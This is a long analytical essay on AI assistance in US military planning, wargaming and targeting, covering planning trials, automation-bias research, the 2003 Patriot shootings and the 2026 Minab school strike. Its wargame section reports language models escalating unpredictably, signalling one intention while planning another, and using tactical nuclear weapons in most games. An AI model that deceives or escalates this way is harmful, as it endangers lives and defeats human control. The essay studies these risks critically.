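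The percentages are scores for the plans, not for the battles that would have followed. A plan can be valid, with workable fuel, timing and weapons, and still pursue the wrong aim or do what the enemy expects. The trial is good evidence that software can combine a lot of processed data into a workable scheme, which the Marine hierarchy counts mostly as cognition. It is weaker evidence about judgement as a step in understanding, because the briefing supplied the commander's intent. The software did not have to do what Captain Takashima did when he saw that his orders no longer fitted the enemy in front of him.

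### Joining the steps together

According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for planning staffs to use. Even when each step is highly accurate, errors can accumulate over the whole process. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and went uncorrected, about 67 per cent of finished plans would contain no error (0.97 to the power of 13). At 90 per cent per step, the figure would be about 25 per cent. Having people check the work between steps could raise these figures considerably, but would slow planning.

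In May 2026 the Air Force tried a short chain of AI tools. Six companies and a military team built tools for the three functions of the earlier trials, according to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One tool proposed actions, another ranked ways to carry them out, and a third added the support each would need. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools, so one chain could combine products from competing companies. Airmen and members of the Space Force looked for faults in the tools' reasoning and reported them to developers sitting just behind them.

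Captain Adam Sochia said that his team could now do a task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour it had taken to do it once the week before. This is one team's experience after a week of practice, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier comparison of crews. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was still under way, and mentioned only "initial trends" towards faster decisions. No results have been published for the test of most interest, which is whether errors in the first tool spread to the third.

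Ohlund also pointed out that an air battle manager may not order an attack in space or cyberspace, but is supposed to prepare the options for a general who can. He wants software to do that preparation. A faster chain therefore sends more options to the same few generals, but gives its operators no new authority to choose among them.

A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the next sprint to July 2026. This trial included sudden changes to the rules of engagement. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which crews have to weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to those of command, but they lack the standard on which the 97 per cent figure was based. Graders have to decide which trade-off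 they prefer, and two experienced officers may grade the same plan differently.

### Language models that draft plans

Not all DASH tools were language models, but Army researchers had tested a language model as a planner in 2024. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich built COA-GPT, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a mission, a description of the ground and forces, and some military doctrine, and asked it for a course of action. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers ran the plans in a version of the computer game *StarCraft II* adapted to represent a military operation.

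COA-GPT wrote plans in seconds and achieved its objectives better than programs that had learned the game by trial and error, but it lost more of its own troops. Whether that made it the better planner depends on how many soldiers the objective was worth. This is a judgement of value, and the researchers had already made one when they designed their scoring system.

Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major writing in a Marine Corps University journal, makes a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*. He accepts that COA-GPT could speed up planning and ease the load on staffs, but warns against relying too much on numbers. He cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who used counts of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. The counts looked exact but did not show whether the United States was winning. Training or selecting a planning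 program by a score risks the same mistake, because the program will favour whatever raises the score.

A case study in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) was less favourable. It found that Donovan, a military language-model system made by Scale AI and offered to the Army, lacked the computational and geospatial reasoning that a staff needs to work out, for instance, how long a brigade will take to reach a river. Not all AI planners in 2025 had this weakness. The DASH 3 tools handled fuel, timing and routes on a map, and programs such as DART had checked movement tables in 1990. Wilcox and Pfaff warn the Army against both neglecting such technology and believing exaggerated claims for it. The Marine Corps gave a similar warning in 1996.

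Other critics doubt that faster drafting solves the right problem. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that what headquarters now lack most is "the willingness to say no", not time. The DASH 2 figures partly support him, because a staff that used to compare three options can now have hundreds, and someone with authority must reject nearly all of them. But time was also scarce for crews who had an hour and spent 19 minutes on plans that failed about half the time.

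### Language models in wargames

Wargames test leaders' judgement more directly than planning drills do, because players have to decide how far to escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight imaginary countries. Each day, every country chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended towards arms races. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, most often with a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual safety training. No people played the same game, so the study could not show whether officers would have escalated less.

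Later that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national security experts to play teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but were sometimes more aggressive, and results varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the discussion. When the models simulated a debate among the players, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

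That last finding matters for anyone who wants to use models as opponents, because a staff might rehearse against a simulated general described as cautious but face the model's usual behaviour instead. The discussion among Kennedy's advisers in 1962 was useful because they disagreed.

Both studies used models that are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a newer test in February 2026, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence.

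The newer models therefore reasoned much better about an opponent without becoming more restrained. This is evidence against the Air Force's blanket statement that AI lacks reasoning, but it supports the Air Force's wish to keep people in charge of nuclear deterrence. The games are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis. Payne had no human players for comparison, and the models' choices depend on the game's rules and instructions. People also take risks in a game that they would not take with real cities. Lamparth's design, which gave experts and software the same crisis, would be worth repeating with 2026 models.

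### Unfamiliar rules and uncertain events

Two tests from outside the armed forces bear on the claims in doctrine. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game. The test is relevant to judgement as a step in understanding, because a player has to work out what is going on before making a sensible plan.

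When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported that a newer model scored 62.7 per cent using its Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its notes. The same model scored 99.9 per cent using another harness with memory features designed by OpenAI.

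The foundation uses 62.7 to compare the model with others, because the harness was the same for all of them. Someone buying a complete system might care more about 99.9. The gap also helps to explain DASH 3, where the best tool succeeded partly because a company had carefully prepared the data. In both tests, the result depended partly on what people had built around the program.

These scores largely refute the argument that software cannot cope with a situation for which nobody has written the rules. They are weaker evidence about war, because each puzzle's rules are hidden but consistent, and the player can experiment without risking lives. In the Air Force's terms, the game is unfamiliar but may still be merely complicated, because nothing in it changes its behaviour to defeat the player.

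The other test is forecasting. In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament run by Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Forecasters score well by giving higher probabilities than the other entrants to things that happen, but they lose many points for false confidence. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 60 per cent chance and one forecaster gives it 80. If it happens, that forecaster gains about 29 points (100 times the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.6). If it does not, the forecaster loses about 69 (using 0.2/0.4).

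Tetlock's experts had done badly at long-range political forecasting, so a machine's win over people in such a contest is a serious result. It bears on judgement in the Marine sense of working out what may come next, and weakens any claim that uncertainty alone makes machines fail. However, luck may partly explain one season's result, and a program can update every forecast daily while people have other work. The organisers also choose questions with clear answers that usually arrive within months, whereas a headquarters often has to notice which question to ask. Deciding what an outcome is worth, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, is a separate task from forecasting it.

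### An enemy who studies the software

None of these trials tested a planning program for long against an enemy who was learning how to beat it. The closest to a success in such a test came in 2022, when Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and break them. Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Its opponents were people who adapted and lied, but they did not know that one player was a machine, so they had no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. The Go program KataGo, by contrast, lost to a much weaker program trained to find its weaknesses.

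A fair test would give a capable "red" team, playing the enemy, the same planning software for several months. The team could work out which signals the software relies on, feed it false ones, and see whether the battle managers noticed. Ideally, some crews would face the same team without the software, to show whether people alone are harder to fool. A two-week sprint with friendly developers in the room is a sensible way to find early faults, but it cannot replace this kind of test.

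The Air Force is working on artificial opponents for its wargames. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that in 2025 the Air Force asked companies for AI agents that could represent every entity in a wargame and respond on their own as events unfolded. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the Air Force planned to use the same tools for both sides. He hoped that simulated commanders might help represent the fog of war, which he said was "not something we really know how to incorporate".

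Niewood also said that adversaries may think differently from Americans. China has not recently fought a major war, so analysts have little to check a simulated Chinese commander against. If the planning software and the simulated enemy come from similar language models, they may share blind spots. A plan could then do well in thousands of simulated battles because the simulated enemy never makes the obvious reply.

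Software for planning campaigns is harder to test. A DASH crew can face similar scenarios with and without software, but nobody can rerun a war to make the same comparison. The battle managers in Las Vegas can learn whether a program chose a suitable weapon, but a wrong plan there only lowers a score, so they never have to answer for deaths that resulted from accepting the program's advice.

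## Whether machine assistance leaves human judgement intact

The Marine Corps and the Air Force both assume that a machine can assist judgement without displacing it. Whether it can depends on how people behave once the machine has given them an answer. Battle managers in the Air Force's Las Vegas trials spent much of their time looking for faults in the software. An officer who has used the same program for a year, and found it right nearly every day, has little reason to keep looking so hard.

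### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It produces errors of commission, in which somebody acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which somebody misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both in 1999, using a simple flight simulator. Students watched a set of gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid, usually right, that announced events needing a response. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time.

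This can happen to diligent people too. Suppose an analyst checks 200 labels a day and the program gets one of them wrong. The other 199 checks find no error, so the analyst gradually spends less time on each, and on most days nothing bad follows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

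A better program can weaken the human check on it and still reduce the total number of mistakes. If a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a person catches half its errors, 5 per cent of the results are wrong. If the program's error rate falls to 1 per cent and the person catches only a tenth of its errors, 0.9 per cent are wrong. The person then contributes almost nothing, which becomes dangerous when conditions change and the program's error rate rises again.

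Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Radiologists get a good deal of practice with feedback, which ought to make their intuition fairly trustworthy, but wrong suggestions still misled many of them.

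### Experiments on friend and foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In these rounds they gave an initial answer, then usually received a recommendation that was said to come from a human analyst or an AI program and was right or wrong at random. They could then keep or change their answer.

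Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. As their knowledge and experience of AI increased, their willingness to switch on an AI program's advice rose and then fell. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

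However, much of the advice was right, so switching does not by itself show automation bias. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because during practice they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. The study is therefore better evidence about when people rely on AI than about when they rely on it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These shares are low partly because they include trials with correct advice.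 For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still in training. Members of the public switched almost as often in one case as in the other.

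Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from a program that deserves trust. They find that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected if the total includes every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is 519). If so, many of the supposed rejections must be cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

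The main result is encouraging but narrow. The cadets were students, and they had scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the model adjusted for that difference. They had no superior demanding more targets. The design also protected them from bias, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas staff officers often see the machine's label first.

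### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as combined failures of people and machines, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because crews normally left the automatic settings in place.

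The first was the British Tornado, shot down on 23 March after the system misclassified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had few ways to check the system's classification. They sent the electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

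The crew had some context that the machine lacked. Iraq's air force was not flying, so an Iraqi missile of this type was unlikely, but the classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The training and the settings had thus introduced automation bias well before the Tornado appeared. Even a sceptical crew might have fired, because they had only a minute to decide, the system had labelled the contact hostile, and they had received no reply.

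The second shooting came on 2 April, after commanders had tried to control the Patriots more closely by keeping their launchers on standby. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a Patriot unit tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare them, but did not understand that this would allow the system to fire because it was in automatic mode. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

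A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that Patriot missile batteries had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign. At that scale even a very rare error will happen, and the crew who encounter it will have seen the system work correctly every time before.

### Losing a skill, and taking over without warning

AFDN 25-1 raises the question of how much experience people lose by trusting the machine. Nobody seems to have measured this in commanders, but there is some evidence from doctors and pilots.

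In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but any loss of skill would have happened within three months.

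Pilots' thinking skills declined more than their handling of the aircraft. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off various parts of the automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who habitually monitored what the automation was doing seemed to keep these skills better.

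An analyst who looks at drone images all day does work much like the Polish doctors', so their result probably applies fairly well. It applies less directly to generals, who have always left most of the analysis to a staff, but they did that analysis themselves when they were young. Captains who let a program compare courses of action from their first day may never acquire the skill, and a before-and-after study would not detect the loss because it would have no earlier period of unaided work to compare.

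A related difficulty arises when a machine stops and a person has to take over. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and wings were sound. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never worked out what was happening. All 228 people aboard died less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

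The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 that automation takes over the easy work, which deprives people of practice, and leaves them the hardest cases, which it can't handle. War makes this problem worse because an enemy can choose when the automation fails. If jamming cuts a headquarters off from its planning software, the staff may still have a printed plan but not know why the program selected it or which assumptions have just failed. They may also never have learned to plan without the software, whereas pilots learn to fly before they use an autopilot.

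### What Marines now use

The main AI system in American targeting is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to fighting units, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how the software, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq.

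Military Times, citing Pentagon figures, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Its frequent errors remind users to check it. Research on automation bias suggests that they will find it harder to stay alert when its accuracy reaches 99 per cent.

Marines now also use Maven for routine work. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reported in June that the Corps had ordered every unit to start reporting its operations through a tool inside Maven on 7 July, in place of manual situation reports. MCDP 6 warned that doubts drop out of reports as the reports move up the chain of command. If a lieutenant writes that the activity in the woods may be nothing, the tool's designers have to make sure that a summary keeps that doubt.

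The Corps has an explicit rule for ordinary text. *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) describes a January message that made GenAI.mil, a Pentagon chatbot service, the standard tool. Users must independently verify its output before putting it into official products, and they remain accountable for the result. The service may not handle classified data, so the rule applies to staff papers much more than to targeting. Independent verification is demanding because asking the same model again does not count, and neither does comparing its summary with the source document when the error came from that document.

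The Corps also requires every Marine to take an online AI course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. Task & Purpose reports that it covers awareness and practical use and includes interviews with Marine specialists. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, so a short course might increase reliance without teaching people when to doubt AI. This is uncertain because the curve compares different people and does not track the same people through a course. Marines learned a more useful lesson about how AI can fail in an earlier experiment, when they got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults and hiding under a cardboard box.

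Knowledge of a program's faults also goes out of date. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* points out that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. An officer who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to learn the next one's faults from scratch.

### The hearing of September 2026

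On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. It opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004, where Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

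The witnesses doubted that people who approve AI-supported targets still have time for that kind of look. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that a small change in the input to a statistical system can greatly change its output, and that nobody may be able to reconstruct afterwards how the system reached a recommendation.

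The arithmetic supports their concern. War on the Rocks reports Project Maven's claim that it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. One commander approving them all, working round the clock, would have about 17 seconds for each. If a hundred officers shared the work, also round the clock, they would have nearly half an hour per target, which might be enough if they had good information and were allowed to reject targets.

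*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance that "humans make decisions". It adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in reaching them. Hegseth's statement can be true even if those humans contribute very little to the decisions.

### AI's part in the Minab strike

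The hearing also covered an American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the two countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died.

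Some facts about the strike are well supported. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016. The school had its own website. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and used Maven across the campaign. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials meant to hold it until after the elections at the earliest.

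Unnamed officials involved in that investigation say excessive reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says some personnel expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility for the data or for finding faults in it.

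Other officials, speaking to The New York Times (2026) in March, thought human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. Former military officials gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Explanations that blame AI and those that blame human error are partly compatible, because people may have supplied the bad data and others may have trusted software to catch it. But nobody has shown publicly that Maven, or the Claude language model built into it, proposed the school as a target. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

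If staff expected Maven to warn them, they made an error of omission like those in Skitka's simulator, where people took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Maven may not have been meant to give such warnings.

The site also passed several human reviews, including by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors would together miss only about 3 per cent (0.5 to the power of 5). But if all five trust the same outdated record, they may miss nearly every error in it. Another reviewer's approval would have added little protection, but a fresh satellite image or a search for the school's website might have saved the children.

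### Training, design and practice without the tool

Training can reduce automation bias if trainees see the machine fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues taught 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen some of its failures in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some risk of automation bias remained. The results of the cadet study are consistent with this, but they may reflect the kind of student West Point admits rather than what it teaches. A Marine course could let each student rely on a tool for an hour and then show them what it had got wrong.

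*Interface design* can reduce over-reliance on the machine by making people think before they see its answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs, for example those that made people decide first, worked better than explanations alone. People liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a headquarters short of time. A simpler improvement would be to show the age of the evidence beside every label. The New York Times reported that the imagery for Minab was seven years old.

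Palantir has reportedly added functions to Maven that search for reasons to reject a target. A program that lists reasons against a strike could help people more than one that only proposes strikes. But staff may come to treat a lack of objections from the program as approval, as some may have done at Minab.

Armed forces can also practise without their tools. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A headquarters could do the same by switching off its planning software during an exercise, preferably without warning, since the Air France crew had no warning either. This takes training time, and the staff will perform worse that day, so commanders who grade every exercise on speed will be tempted to leave the software on.

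The strongest argument for machine assistance is that people do badly without it. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had used a poor method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. One officer doubted the target but failed to get the strike stopped. The Belgrade strike had nearly every element of the Minab story, without any modern AI. On the cruiser *Vincennes*, the computer's data showed the Iranian airliner climbing while sailors reported that it was diving towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat that as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine.

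People with machines can also outperform people alone. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 338 breast cancers, while those reading scans in the usual way found 262 in a group of almost the same size. The radiologists using AI did 44 per cent less reading, without a significant increase in false alarms. This is consistent with Dratsch's result, because a good program can mislead doctors when it is wrong and still help them on average.

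The Swedish researchers could count the cancers because doctors confirm them with a biopsy. Officers seldom get such clear confirmation of whether a targeting decision was right. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American use of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians. At the September hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes on Iran. Without those checks, officers cannot learn when to trust or overrule Maven.
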